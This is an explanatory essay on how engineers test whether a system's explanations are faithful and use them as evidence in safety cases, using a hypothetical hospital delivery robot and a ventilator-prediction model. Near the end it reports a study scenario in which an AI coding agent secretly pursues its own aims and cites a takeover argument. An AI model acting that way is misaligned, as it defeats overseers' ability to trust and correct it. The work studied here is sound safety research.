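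*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), on methods that describe a network's internal states in words, points out that part of an explanation can go untested. Suppose a robot displays "Slowing: person ahead, badge not recognised". If it speeds up when engineers remove the person, they have confirmed the first part of the message but have not learned whether the unrecognised badge also made the robot slow down.

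Engineers can test some explanations by editing a step and seeing whether the decision changes, as Lanham and colleagues did with models' written reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) adds a stricter score, which counts a decision as faithful only if it follows from the stated step both before and after the edit. A decision that matches the step before the edit could still come from a shortcut that ignores the step.

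*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares whether a change to the input altered the decision with whether the explanation mentions that change. The robot could fail this test by leaving out a nurse who affected its speed or by mentioning a poster that didn't affect it. But some influences, such as habits a model acquired in training, are not in the input, so engineers can't remove them for a test. According to the paper, these influences can shape the explanation as well as the decision.

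### Repeating the test and predicting behaviour

The engineers can check whether explanations stay stable by repeating each run with slightly different lighting or with the volunteer half a step to the left. This is one of the easier tests because it doesn't require knowing the true cause of the system's behavior.

Pathak and Krishna asked six language models to choose the cause of a failure from a list that included "cannot be determined", and found that the order of the options strongly affected some models' answers. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that they checked, the models chose "cannot be determined" 78 to 100 per cent of the time when it came last, but at most 6 per cent of the time when it came first. One model picked the second option 33 out of 35 times when "cannot be determined" came first, whatever had happened.

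But a consistent explanation may still be wrong. A robot that always cited a person as the reason for its actions would pass this test perfectly. Sometimes the explanation should change, for example if the robot reacts only to people within four metres and the volunteer is moved from 3.9 to 4.1 metres away.

Another approach is to ask people to predict the robot's next action from its explanations, a test known as simulatability. The questions have to be about new situations, because anyone who reads a message about a slowdown already knows that the robot slowed. This version is called counterfactual simulatability, and *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), on programs that recognise emotions in faces, lists it among the established tests of faithfulness.

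Suppose nurses predict whether the robot will slow down in twenty new corridor scenes. Those who have read its messages get 85 per cent right, and those who haven't get 70 per cent. The messages account for only the 15-point difference, because nurses can get 70 per cent right using common sense.

Simulatability is a suitable test for explanations that people will use to anticipate a robot, but a false explanation can pass if it happens to predict well. For example, "visiting hours" would let nurses predict most of the robot's detours even though they aren't the reason for them. An explanation such as "position error 14 centimetres" may be exactly right and still fail the test, because it doesn't help a nurse who doesn't know the limit.

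### Causes nobody planted

The most serious gap in these tests is that, like the hint experiments, they cover only causes that somebody thought of. Suppose builders install a skylight near ward 8, and the afternoon glare makes the robot's camera detect a person who isn't there. No trial included a skylight, and the robot's explanation model has no branch for glare, so the robot reports "Slowing: person ahead" in an empty corridor.

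More testing doesn't easily solve this, as Burton (2022) explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. The failure rate in tests would be a good estimate of the failure rate in use if failures were equally likely for every input and the tests covered enough inputs. But learned systems tend to fail under particular conditions, and for complex systems nobody can fully know how often those conditions will occur. Burton recommends combining tests with evidence about the model's weaknesses and their causes.

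The same limit applies when a robot checks its own assumptions. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, describe a simulated robot that arranges blocks on a table. The designers list the assumptions behind the robot's decisions and write a program to check each one. The robot can then report which assumptions are false, its chance of success, and what that chance would be if an assumption changed.

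In one run, the robot put its chance of success at 5 per cent and reported that this would be 75 per cent if one assumption about gripping the blocks were true. The assumption later became true, and the estimate rose to about 75 per cent. The same statistical model produced both estimates, so their agreement is limited evidence that the explanation was correct. Across 19 test runs, the model separated successes from failures well (0.916 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But if the designers have left out an assumption, the robot can report "All my assumptions are satisfied" while it is failing.

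An average error rate can hide a robot's failure to explain slowdowns that the engineers did not plant. If planted causes account for 95 per cent of slowdowns on the ward and the robot explains 90 per cent of those correctly, its overall accuracy is 85.5 per cent even if it gets all the slowdowns with other causes wrong. Those slowdowns may matter most to an assessor because the engineers did not foresee them.

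Engineers can estimate how common unlisted causes are by thoroughly investigating a random sample of real slowdowns. If they investigate 300 and find no unlisted cause, they can be 95 per cent confident that such causes account for less than about 1 per cent of slowdowns. These investigations take a lot of work, and the estimate assumes that investigators recognise an unfamiliar cause when they see one.

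### What one message is worth

In the 200 runs with a volunteer, the robot gave the person as the reason 90 per cent of the time. A robot that always displayed "Slowing: person ahead" would have scored 100 per cent. The engineers therefore also need to know how often the message appears when a person is not the reason. Suppose they uncover the glass doors, keep the corridor empty and do another 200 runs in which the robot slows, and the message appears in 60 of them, or 30 per cent.

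The value of the message as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the message if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the robot slowed because of a person, so the ratio is 0.90/0.30 = 3. To update a belief, the assessor multiplies the odds by this ratio:

odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio.

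If the assessor was 80 per cent sure before reading the message, the odds were 4 to 1. They are now 12 to 1, so the assessor should be about 92 per cent (12/13) sure.

| Message appears when a person was the reason | Message appears when something else was | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the message, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 99% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 80% |

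When a person really was the reason, the robot names them equally often in all three rows, so a test that used only volunteers could not distinguish these explainers. With 200 runs of each kind, the estimated ratio has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.4 to 3.7, which puts the final belief between 91 and 94 per cent.

Useful evidence must also be able to count against the claim. If the robot in the middle row slows and the message does not appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.70, or 1/7, and the assessor's belief falls from 80 to 36 per cent. In the last row, the assessor's belief stays at 80 per cent whether or not the message appears.

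Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, recommend the logarithm of this ratio as one measure of evidence. The mathematician I. J. Good developed it from codebreaking work during the Second World War. They also use a measure from the economist John Maynard Keynes, which compares the assessor's belief before and after seeing the evidence:

log [ P(claim | evidence) / P(claim) ].

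The rise from 80 to 92 per cent scores only 0.06 on Keynes's measure, using logarithms to base 10. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a score of 0.26 as "rather lukewarm". But the score can't be high when the assessor was already fairly sure, so Good's measure is better for comparing explainers.

Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed putting figures on confidence negatively and one viewed it positively. Their doubts apply to the starting figure of 80 per cent, because it is a judgement. The other two probabilities are better supported because they come from trials, but they hold only for conditions like those in the trials.

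### When an unsafe robot would give the same explanations

A safety case needs to establish more than why the robot slowed on one occasion. Suppose the claim is that the robot detects people in time, and the evidence is a log of 1,000 accurate "person ahead" messages. A robot that often misses patients lying on trolleys could produce the same log, because it gives no message when it misses someone. The log is about as likely to come from an unsafe robot as from a safe one (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it adds almost no support to the claim. Even an accurate explanation is not evidence of safety if an unsafe system would be just as likely to give it.

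Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from the Second World War to show that true evidence can support the wrong conclusion. The US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in planes that had returned from combat. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines had 1.11, so the fuselage seemed to need more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the count left out the planes that had not returned. Planes could evidently survive hits to the fuselage, but many of those hit in the engine had crashed, so the engines needed the armour. The robot's log has a similar bias, because it records only the people the robot detected.

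The assessor should therefore ask for explanations from situations where a safe robot and an unsafe one would differ. Suppose the robot slows for a patient on a trolley outside ward 6 and reports that it detected a person. If trials have shown that it rarely reports this when only the glass doors made it slow, the explanation adds real support.

Checking only that an explanation exists may lead an assessor to claim too much. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested a similar shortcut on 64 artificial cases about the records that software agents leave behind. A rule that accepted any record containing a trace of the decision claimed too much in 75 per cent of cases. A method that checked for particular facts, such as who acted and on what authority, never claimed too much, but its average accuracy was only 56 per cent.

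### Faults shared by the controller and the explainer

Even a faithful message can repeat a sensor error. If the controller mistakes a reflection in the glass doors for a person, the explainer will still report "Slowing: person ahead", because both use the same picture. The message is therefore weak evidence that anybody was there.

Shared faults also make it easy to count the same evidence twice. If two independent messages each have a likelihood ratio of 3, together they have a ratio of 9 and raise the assessor's belief from 80 to 97 per cent. But if the robot's screen and the hospital's language-model agent both produce their messages from the same camera picture, a picture that misleads one will probably mislead the other. If the second message always repeats the first, it adds nothing, and the belief should stay at the 92 per cent reached after the first message.

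Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence, E₂, changes belief in a claim C by the factor

P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁),

where E₁ is the evidence the assessor already has. The factor is large when E₂ would be surprising given E₁ alone but is likely if the claim is also true. Another message from the same picture is no surprise whether or not the claim is true. A reading from a pressure sensor in the floor would be far more useful.

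*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) contains a worked example with the same structure. Engineers write a program from a specification and use the same specification to build the test oracle, which decides whether the program passes its tests. If the specification is wrong, the program and the oracle are both likely to be wrong, so the oracle may approve a faulty program. With the example's probabilities, a correct program passes 98.53 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 33.07 per cent, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 3.

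The engineers can then check, before testing, that the specification is good enough to test against. If the specification passes this check, an incorrect program passes the tests only 13.33 per cent of the time, and the ratio rises to about 7.5. Bloomfield and Rushby made up the probabilities, but the example shows why it can be better to check what the two parts share than to run more of the same tests. For the delivery robot, that could mean checking the camera or the floor map.

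An explainer that shares nothing with the controller, such as a separate program connected to a ceiling camera, could show whether a person was in the corridor, but not whether the robot slowed because of that person. The controller's own log could show why the robot slowed, but it can't independently confirm that anyone was there. An assessor who wants to establish both facts should use both sources.

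Separate equipment can still have the same weaknesses. Two cameras may both fail in dim light, and two neural networks trained on pictures of standing adults may both miss a patient on a trolley. Engineers can test for shared weaknesses by introducing faults that could affect both parts, such as dim lighting, and counting how often the controller and the explainer are wrong on the same run. If each is wrong on 10 per cent of runs and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1 per cent. If both are wrong on the same 8 per cent of runs, most of their errors coincide, and the explainer will usually fail to reveal the controller's mistakes.

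## Explanations in a written safety argument

An assessor can use error rates and likelihood ratios to judge how much weight one message deserves. A safety case must also show how that message supports the conclusion that the system is safe enough to use, and existing standards give little guidance on this. According to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), the two clinical safety standards of Britain's National Health Service do not define how a safety case should provide evidence about an AI system's transparency or interpretability. The paper proposes a framework that would let clinical safety officers use explanations as structured evidence in the documents they already write.

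A safety case does not need to include explanations. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* presents a safety case for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, although the system's learned models do not explain their outputs. Explanations are therefore worth including only if they support claims that other evidence does not settle.

### Claims that explanations can support

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) gives a good reason to want more than performance tests. Engineers normally verify software against a specification, but learned medical systems often have no clear specification. Developers tend to use doctors' performance as the standard instead, although doctors differ from one another, vary over time and sometimes disagree about the best treatment. If an explanation shows which measurements a model relies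 on, doctors can also check whether relying on them makes medical sense.

For the delivery robot, the corresponding claim is that its learned controller slows in response to people rather than glass doors. If so, 200 successful runs outside ward 6 are a reason to expect success outside ward 8 too. Explanations can support this claim once engineers have tested how faithful they are. The claim also requires trials that present people and doors separately, tests with children, wheelchairs and trolleys, and an independent count of the people the robot missed.

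Explanations can also support a claim that engineers have understood and removed a known fault. Suppose the robot sometimes stops suddenly outside ward 6, its log gives a poor position estimate as the cause, and the engineers cover the ward's glass doors with a matt film. If the fault occurred on one run in ten before the change, 30 clean runs afterwards would be decent evidence of a repair, because an unrepaired robot would complete them only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). The explanation gives a reason to expect the repair to last and suggests where else the fault might occur, such as at a glass partition near radiology. To confirm the cause, the engineers should remove the film and see whether the fault returns. They must also check for new faults, since the film might hide people approaching from behind the doors.

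A third claim is that an operator can intervene in time. Suppose that, 15 seconds before it reaches the icy courtyard ramp, the robot announces that it will cross. A nurse takes 4 seconds to notice the message, 5 to read it and 3 to decide, and the robot takes 2 to stop. That leaves one second to spare, so a nurse who takes 2 seconds longer to notice will be too late. The safety case therefore needs the proportion of nurses who stop the robot in time in realistic trials, because an average time could hide many failures. It also needs evidence that the stop button works and that the robot warns the nurse whenever it heads for the ramp.

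### The Ward and Habli pattern

An assurance case pattern is a reusable argument with blanks for the details of each project. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, offer patterns for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, deal with the narrower claim that people can understand a model well enough. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) gives the form of their top claim:

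The {ML Model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}.

The first blank names the model. The second specifies the kind of interpretability, because a model that people can read directly needs different evidence from one that requires a post-hoc method. The context covers time, setting and audience. The team should ask why the project needs interpretability, and should set requirements, before filling in the blanks.

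Ward, one of the pattern's creators, wrote further guidance for the University of York that helps with the claims underneath. This guidance, *Interpretability techniques*, starts with the requirements, then covers the type of interpretability, the technique, the format and audience, and finally the evaluation. Each step can become a box (node) in the argument diagram. The table below uses these steps to fill in the pattern twice for the delivery robot, with invented details.

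| Node | For a nurse in the corridor | For an investigator after a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | She can tell whether to step in | The investigator can find the cause |
| Model | Speed controller, version 12 | Speed controller, version 12 |
| Type of interpretability | The reason for one slowdown | The full chain from sensor readings to speed |
| Time | Within a second of the slowdown | Up to a year later |
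| Setting | A busy ward, perhaps while pushing a bed | An office, with other records to compare |
| Audience | Hospital staff without engineering training | A safety engineer |
| Technique | A sentence built from the controller's log | The log itself and a replay in simulation |
| Format | A few words on the screen | A table with times and sensor values |
| Test with the audience | Nurses step in when they should | Investigators find faults that engineers planted |
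| Test of faithfulness | The message names planted causes correctly | The log and replay match the real run |

The two columns need separate arguments, even though the model is the same. A trial with nurses would not show whether the log keeps enough detail for an investigator. Ward notes in *Interpretability requirements* that one project may need to explain accidents for legal reasons, while another cannot allow any accident and needs to predict the model's behaviour. *Artificial intelligence explainability* adds that service providers need explanations of the whole model before they deploy it and of individual decisions afterwards.

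Ward's *Interpretability evaluation* separates two tests of an explanation, whether it satisfies its audience and whether it is faithful to the model. A developer who surveys the nurses but skips the test with planted causes has therefore completed only half of the evaluation.

"Sufficiently" is the hardest word to define in the top claim. Its threshold has to come from a safety requirement, for instance that nurses stop at least 95 per cent of the robots heading for the ramp. *Ethical Assurance* quotes guidance by Hawkins and colleagues that treats interpretability as a safety requirement only when developers have clearly linked it to safety outcomes. Without that link, a robot could satisfy the pattern by faithfully explaining why it kept hitting people. The interpretability claim should therefore sit beneath a safety claim, such as "engineers find and remove the cause of every near miss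 before the robot returns to work".

### A safety argument for a ventilator model

Jia and colleagues show how explanations can fit into a more complete argument. Their example is intensive care patients who have a tube in the windpipe because they can't breathe unaided. Doctors who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but leaving it in too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of complications such as pneumonia. Jia and colleagues trained a neural network on MIMIC-III, a dataset of intensive care records, to predict whether a patient would be ready for extubation (removal of the tube) within the next hour.

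The argument uses Goal Structuring Notation, which labels claims G and evidence Sn. The top claim, G0, is that the model meets its safety requirement, "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". Two context boxes identify the model and the requirement. The argument splits G0 into claims about four stages of development, which a third context box describes.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | State of the argument |
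|---|---|---|---|
| Data | G1: the data are suitable | None in this argument | Undeveloped |
| Choice of model | G2: the choice weighs performance against explainability; G8: the network outperforms interpretable models | Sn1: performance scores | Supported |
| Training | G3: training reflects the safety requirement; G15: so does the choice of trained model | Sn2: influential training cases | Partly developed |
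| Checking (G4) | G5: the software is technically sound | None in this argument | Undeveloped |
| Checking (G4) | G6: performance is demonstrated | Sn1 again | Supported |
| Checking (G4), clinical part (G7) | G9: the model is robust | Sn3: reasons for the counterfactual method; Sn4: counterfactuals for one patient | Partly developed |
| Checking (G4), clinical part (G7) | G10: the model relies on clinically valid factors | Sn5: reasons for the ranking method; Sn6: feature ranking, backed by medical literature and expert review | Supported |

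The structure makes it easy to find what is missing, and Jia and colleagues mark the unfinished parts. Better explanations can't fix the vague wording of G0. "Timely" sets no limit on how often the model may recommend extubation too early, so no test result could clearly show that the model had failed.

#### The choice of model

The network's AUC-ROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, the best of the interpretable models. AUC-ROC measures how well a model separates two groups, and 0.5 is chance. Given 1,000 pairs of patients, each with one patient ready for extubation and one not, the network would rank about 923 pairs correctly and logistic regression about 827. This difference is large enough to justify considering a model that needs post-hoc explanations.

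But an ordinary neural network scored only 0.784 and a random forest 0.748, both worse than logistic regression, so complexity doesn't explain the winning model's advantage. The comparison included only two models that Jia and colleagues describe as intrinsically interpretable, logistic regression and a decision tree. Rudin's argument for interpretable models suggests trying to build a better one before accepting that this task requires a black box.

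The same scores also support G6, but more weakly, because a model can beat five alternatives and still be too inaccurate to use. An assessor would need to know how often the model recommends extubation too early at the threshold doctors will use, but AUC-ROC averages over all thresholds.

#### The excluded patients

Some patients in the records needed the tube again within 48 hours of its removal. Jia and colleagues suspected that these failed extubations would teach the network to recommend removal too soon, so they trained one network without these patients and another with them. They picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. Only the network trained without the failed extubations gave the correct answer, which was to keep the tube in.

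To find out why, they used influence functions, which estimate how a training case affects a particular prediction without removing the case and retraining. For a training case z and a test case t, the influence is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Its gradient, ∇L, shows how the loss would change if each weight in the network changed slightly, and H describes how the gradients change. If I(z, t) is positive, counting case z slightly more in training would make the prediction for t worse. Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were patients whose extubation had failed. Among the most influential patients with failed extubation, more were harmful than helpful, so Jia and colleagues excluded them all from training.

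This is the second kind of claim, that the developers understood a fault and removed it. The explanation fits a sensible medical suspicion, but three cases out of 15 may mean very little, because chance would produce three if failed extubations made up a fifth of the training data. The test patient also came from the cases where the networks disagreed, and other disagreements may have gone the other way.

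Jia and colleagues had already trained both networks, so they could have gathered more direct evidence by counting how often each one recommended extubation too early across all the test patients. That count would need to include patients whose extubation later failed. These are the patients the safety requirement should protect, so leaving them out of the tests as well as the training would hide the most important errors.

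#### A ranking that clinicians expected

To support G10, Jia and colleagues ranked the inputs by their average DeepLIFT scores over the dataset. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity for a patient with its activity for a reference input. Level of sedation ranked first, followed by the fraction of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. The ranking agreed well with clinical expectations, and several top inputs correspond to entries in a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

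The result deserves some weight because it could have been unfavourable. If ethnicity had ranked near the top, the clinicians would have had good reason to stop. Jia and colleagues also argue sensibly for showing clinicians a ranking rather than a set of extracted rules, because doctors can often agree on which factors matter in a complicated case even when they can't agree on a rule.

However, reviewers may approve a ranking because it matches what they expected, and a faulty network could produce one that matches just as well. In Adebayo's experiment, people shown explanations of faulty models failed to recognise the faults. Developers could test their reviewers by mixing in rankings from networks they had deliberately broken. If clinicians approved 18 of 20 rankings from sound networks and 12 of 20 from broken ones, they would be only 1.5 times as likely to approve a ranking from a sound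 network as one from a broken network.

There is a less obvious defeater in the medical records. Staff choose the ventilator's mode and influence sedation and some of the pressures. If they adjust these once they think a patient is nearly ready, the network may have learned to detect the staff's decision. It would still score well on past records and rank the same features highly, but in use its output would repeat what doctors had already concluded. Developers could check for this by testing the network on data from before staff began making such changes.

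Averages can also hide the patients an assessor should worry about. Suppose age adds 0.5 to the score of one patient in fifty and has no effect on the rest. Its average contribution is 0.01, which looks negligible on a chart, yet age could decide the outcome for that patient. Separate rankings for different groups of patients would help reveal such effects.

The explanation method may be wrong or depend on an arbitrary choice. DeepLIFT's results depend on the reference input, and Jia and colleagues used the minimum value of every feature. A patient is unlikely to have the lowest recorded weight, heart rate and blood pressure all at once. For example, suppose a model outputs 2a + b, and a patient has a = 3 and b = 10. With a reference of zero for both, a contributes 6 and b contributes 10. If the reference for b is 8 instead, b contributes only 2, so the ranking reverses although the model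 and patient are the same. The developers should repeat the ranking with several realistic reference patients and report whether the order changes.

Sn5, the reasons for choosing DeepLIFT, partly addresses this concern. Jia and colleagues explain that the method copes with abrupt changes in the network's gradient and with features whose gradient is zero. Those are good reasons to prefer it to a plain gradient, but they do not show that it is faithful to this network. The clinicians' approval does not show this either, because they compared the ranking with medical knowledge and not with the network. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* warns that a misleading explanation can make an assurance case weaker than anyone involved realises.

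#### Counterfactuals for one patient

For G9, Jia and colleagues started with the record of a 78-year-old patient for whom the network recommended continued ventilation, which it does when its score is above 0.5. They used DiCE, a program that searches for varied counterfactuals, to create three altered versions of the record that would change the recommendation to extubation.

| | Original record | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
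|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous breathing trial | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Airway pressure setting (PEEP) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ventilator mode | Original | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Number of other features changed | – | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Total features changed | – | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Score | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five of the 25 features have to change, which shows that the model is robust for this patient. They accept that a result for one patient does not show that the model is robust overall, and call for tests on many more patients.

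Even for this patient, the conclusion is too strong. As with EARL's counterfactuals, there is no guarantee that the search found the smallest change, so the true minimum is at most five and could be less. To claim robustness, the developers need proof, or at least a thorough search, showing that no smaller change reverses the prediction.

All three versions in the table include a completed spontaneous breathing trial, in which the patient tries to breathe with little or no help, so the developers could test that entry first by changing it alone and running the network again. If the recommendation reversed, the model would depend heavily on a single feature, which Jia and colleagues' definition of robustness is meant to exclude. The developers could then do the same for the pressure setting and the ventilator mode, separately and in pairs.

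The number of changed features is also a poor measure of distance. Version 1 raises the breathing rate only from 24 to 26, which could easily happen within minutes. Jia and colleagues themselves suggest measuring robustness by the straight-line distance between two records, which accounts for the size of each change.

They also suggest that counterfactuals could help doctors plan what a patient needs before extubation, although nobody has yet used the model on a ward. A doctor using counterfactuals this way would have to distinguish causes from signs, because lowering the pressure setting from 10 to 5 might change the network's output without improving the patient's ability to breathe.

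#### Valuable but not sufficient

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable for assuring the safety of machine learning in healthcare, but are not sufficient by themselves. They add that their evidence doesn't justify using the network on patients, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. Their conclusion is fair, because the explanations in their study were most useful for raising specific suspicions, such as one about the effect of failed extubations, which the developers could then test in other ways.

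They also sketch safety as a hexagon with six axes: performance, data management, robustness, explainability, the human-machine interface, and other safety controls. The area inside gives a rough impression of how safe the system is. The hexagon usefully shows that explainability is one concern among several, but its area is a poor score, because a system rated 1 on five axes and 0 on robustness fills 67 per cent of the hexagon, while one rated 0.8 on all six fills 64 per cent. Each axis needs its own minimum, since an excellent explanation can't compensate for a model that fails whenever its inputs change slightly.

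### Causal arguments in AI safety cases

More recent work extends safety cases to language models and agents. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety case arguments into five overlapping types: demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based and normative. It also lists kinds of evidence, including empirical results, expert judgement, formal methods and mechanistic evidence about a model's internal workings.

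Different types of argument support different conclusions about the same system. Suppose the hospital's language-model agent never sends a robot over the icy ramp in 1,000 simulated deliveries. The hospital could argue from the test results alone, or compare them with a human dispatcher's record. A causal argument would add that the agent avoids the ramp because it reads the ice warning. This would give the hospital a reason to expect the same behaviour on a different ramp. It would also show how the claim could fail, for example if the warning didn't arrive.

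Lee and colleagues explain that such arguments are difficult because developers discover many of a large model's abilities only after training it. They also regard the internal mechanisms of large neural networks as uninterpretable in causal or mechanistic terms, so an argument that relies on understanding every component can't be fully applied. This view is slightly too pessimistic, since researchers at Anthropic have traced how a model adds two numbers, but tracing one sum falls far short of explaining every routing decision the delivery agent might make.

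A causal argument doesn't always need the full mechanism. If engineers delete the ice warning and the agent then chooses the ramp, they have shown that the warning affects its choice in that situation, even if they don't know how the network processes the warning. They still need reason to think the warning has the same effect in other situations, which further tests can provide.

Lee and colleagues include abduction among the forms of reasoning in AI safety cases. Abduction infers the explanation that best accounts for the observations, so it can go wrong when the true explanation isn't among the ones considered. The agent might avoid the ramp because of the ice warning, because the deliveries in the simulation all took place at night, or because somebody wrote "avoid courtyard" in its notes. These explanations lead to different predictions for an icy afternoon after engineers have deleted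 the note. To make a good causal argument, engineers would list the possible explanations, run tests that distinguish between them and state which ones remain. The agent's own account of its choice can add an explanation to the list, but it doesn't rule out any of the others.

### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A safety case can contain all this evidence and still leave the person approving the system with little idea of what the evidence means. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that this is becoming more common. A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system. Now teams work under greater time pressure, and AI systems can generate coherent documents that nobody involved understands, so a document's coherence, like an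 explanation's plausibility, is not enough to show that it can be relied on.

Barrett and colleagues propose making the decision-maker's understanding something an assessor can examine. The decision-maker needs to understand four things: the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and why the organisation framed the decision as it did. On the last point, a hospital manager might ask why the choice is between two robots when the hospital could hire another porter.

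A document called an Understanding Basis records the grounds for this understanding. It builds on Assurance 2.0, the approach of Bloomfield and Rushby, and covers four points:

- Internal coherence: the argument is logically sound and supports its top claim.
- Tethering: evidence and facts support the argument.
- Felicitous falsehoods: any simplifications are true enough for this decision.
- External coherence: the argument fits what others know, or explains why it differs.

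The conceptual basis comes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin's work on understanding. The check on simplifications is especially useful for explanations, because nearly every explanation leaves something out. "The robot slows for people" may be true enough for a manager choosing which corridors it can use, but too crude for one deciding whether it may carry medicines past patients on trolleys. The developer would have to say what the simplification omits and why the omission doesn't affect the decision.

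The second document, a Personal Understanding Statement, concerns the decision-maker as an individual. It is a small assurance case whose top claim is that the person understands enough to make the decision. For each of the four things to be understood, the person has to demonstrate five abilities, which gives 20 combinations to test. The hospital manager might face questions like these about the safety argument (the questions are invented):

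| Ability | Question for the manager |
|---|---|
| Explain | Why do trials outside ward 6 tell us little about ward 8? |
| Reason | If the robot misses patients on trolleys, which claims fail? |
| Predict | What will the robot do if a nurse steps out while its position estimate is poor? |
| Challenge | Which dangerous fault would never appear in the robot's explanations? |
| Revise | The trial volunteers were all standing adults. What would you now change in the case? |

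The manager also has to record what they don't understand and whether it matters. This is a good idea because nobody running a hospital can follow every calculation in a safety case. A manager who doesn't know how DeepLIFT works could still make a sound decision if an independent specialist has checked it, but the manager needs to know that the ranking came from DeepLIFT to ask for that check.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios. In one, a fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people, and the main danger is that the agent secretly pursues its own aims. The other was the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they chose because it combines great uncertainty with very high stakes. They found that justifying their understanding led them to change the decision, the system and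 the safety argument.

The proposed tests cover all four things and all five abilities, but nobody has taken them yet, so there is no evidence that high scorers make better decisions or that the tests are practical for a busy manager. Some answers would also be easy to rehearse, especially with a language model's help. Questions that require a prediction or a revision in an unfamiliar situation should be harder to fake. Researchers could check whether the tests work by giving managers safety cases with planted flaws, such as a robustness claim based on one patient, and seeing whether high scorers reject them more often.

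A manager could also pass every test and still approve an unsafe robot, because a person can understand an argument perfectly even when its evidence is wrong. The hospital may not have the evidence at all. Barrett and colleagues found that a company building on a frontier AI model would benefit from a safety case for the model, but developers do not currently make these safety cases available to customers. A hospital that buys such a model to run its deliveries would have to build its own safety case without having seen the safety argument for the model.

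## Assurance during operation, after accidents and under regulation

A safety case applies to the robot as the hospital approved it. A few months later, a self-adaptive robot may drive at a different speed or use different corridors, while the safety case stays the same. The hospital then has to find out whether the safety case still applies.

### How an adaptation can invalidate the case

According to its safety case, the delivery robot slows to 0.3 metres per second before it comes within two metres of a person. It detects people at four metres, so it has two metres in which to slow down. If it travels at v metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at a metres per second squared, the distance it needs in metres is

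0.5v + (v² − 0.3²) / 2a.

At the usual speed of 1 metre per second, with braking of 0.8, that comes to 1.07 metres. (The braking figures and the robot's other results in this section are invented.) If the robot's software responds to late deliveries by raising the normal speed to 1.4 metres per second, the robot needs 1.87 metres and the claim still holds. On a wet floor, where braking falls to 0.6, it needs 2.26 metres and the claim is false. The writers of the safety case had no reason to mention wet floors, because at the old speed the robot needed only 1.26 metres on them, but the higher speed makes that omission dangerous.

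The robot could faithfully report "Normal speed raised because deliveries were late" without mentioning braking, which the safety argument depends on. A record of the adaptation can show which assumption it affects, and trigger a suitable check, only if engineers have linked everything the robot can change to the claims that depend on it.

| Adaptation | Part of the case it affects | Response |
|---|---|---|
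| Detour past radiology | The context, which covers only wards 5 to 8 | Warn the operator, unless another claim covers radiology |
| Higher normal speed | The braking argument | Recalculate before the change takes effect |
| Retrained person detector | Detection at four metres, and every trial that relied on it | Repeat the trials before use |
| Detour for six people in the corridor instead of seven | None, if the case covers both routes | Log the change |

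These links don't guarantee a good check. A recalculation that used only the dry-floor figure would approve the higher speed.

Certification specialists have often narrowed the problem by excluding systems that learn in service. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. Its working group, which has members from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway SNCF, regards this limit as a reasonable first step. The limit would exclude a person detector that retrains itself on the ward, but not the other adaptations in the table, because a robot with a fixed detector can still change its speed and route.

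### Updating the case during operation

Radu Calinescu and colleagues developed ENTRUST, a method for building self-adaptive software and an assurance case that changes with it. Before deployment, engineers write the argument and add the evidence that will stay the same, such as proofs about the software that manages the adaptations. They leave placeholders for evidence that depends on the current configuration. During operation, the system updates a probabilistic model from what it observes, uses a model checker to find a configuration that meets its requirements, and fills the placeholders with the results.

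For the delivery robot, one placeholder could hold the braking distance at the current speed. The case would receive a new figure whenever the speed changed, and an assessor could see which evidence supported the robot's behaviour on a particular day. But the argument itself would stay the same. If nobody had included wet floors in the model, the system would keep updating the evidence, but the argument would still be incomplete.

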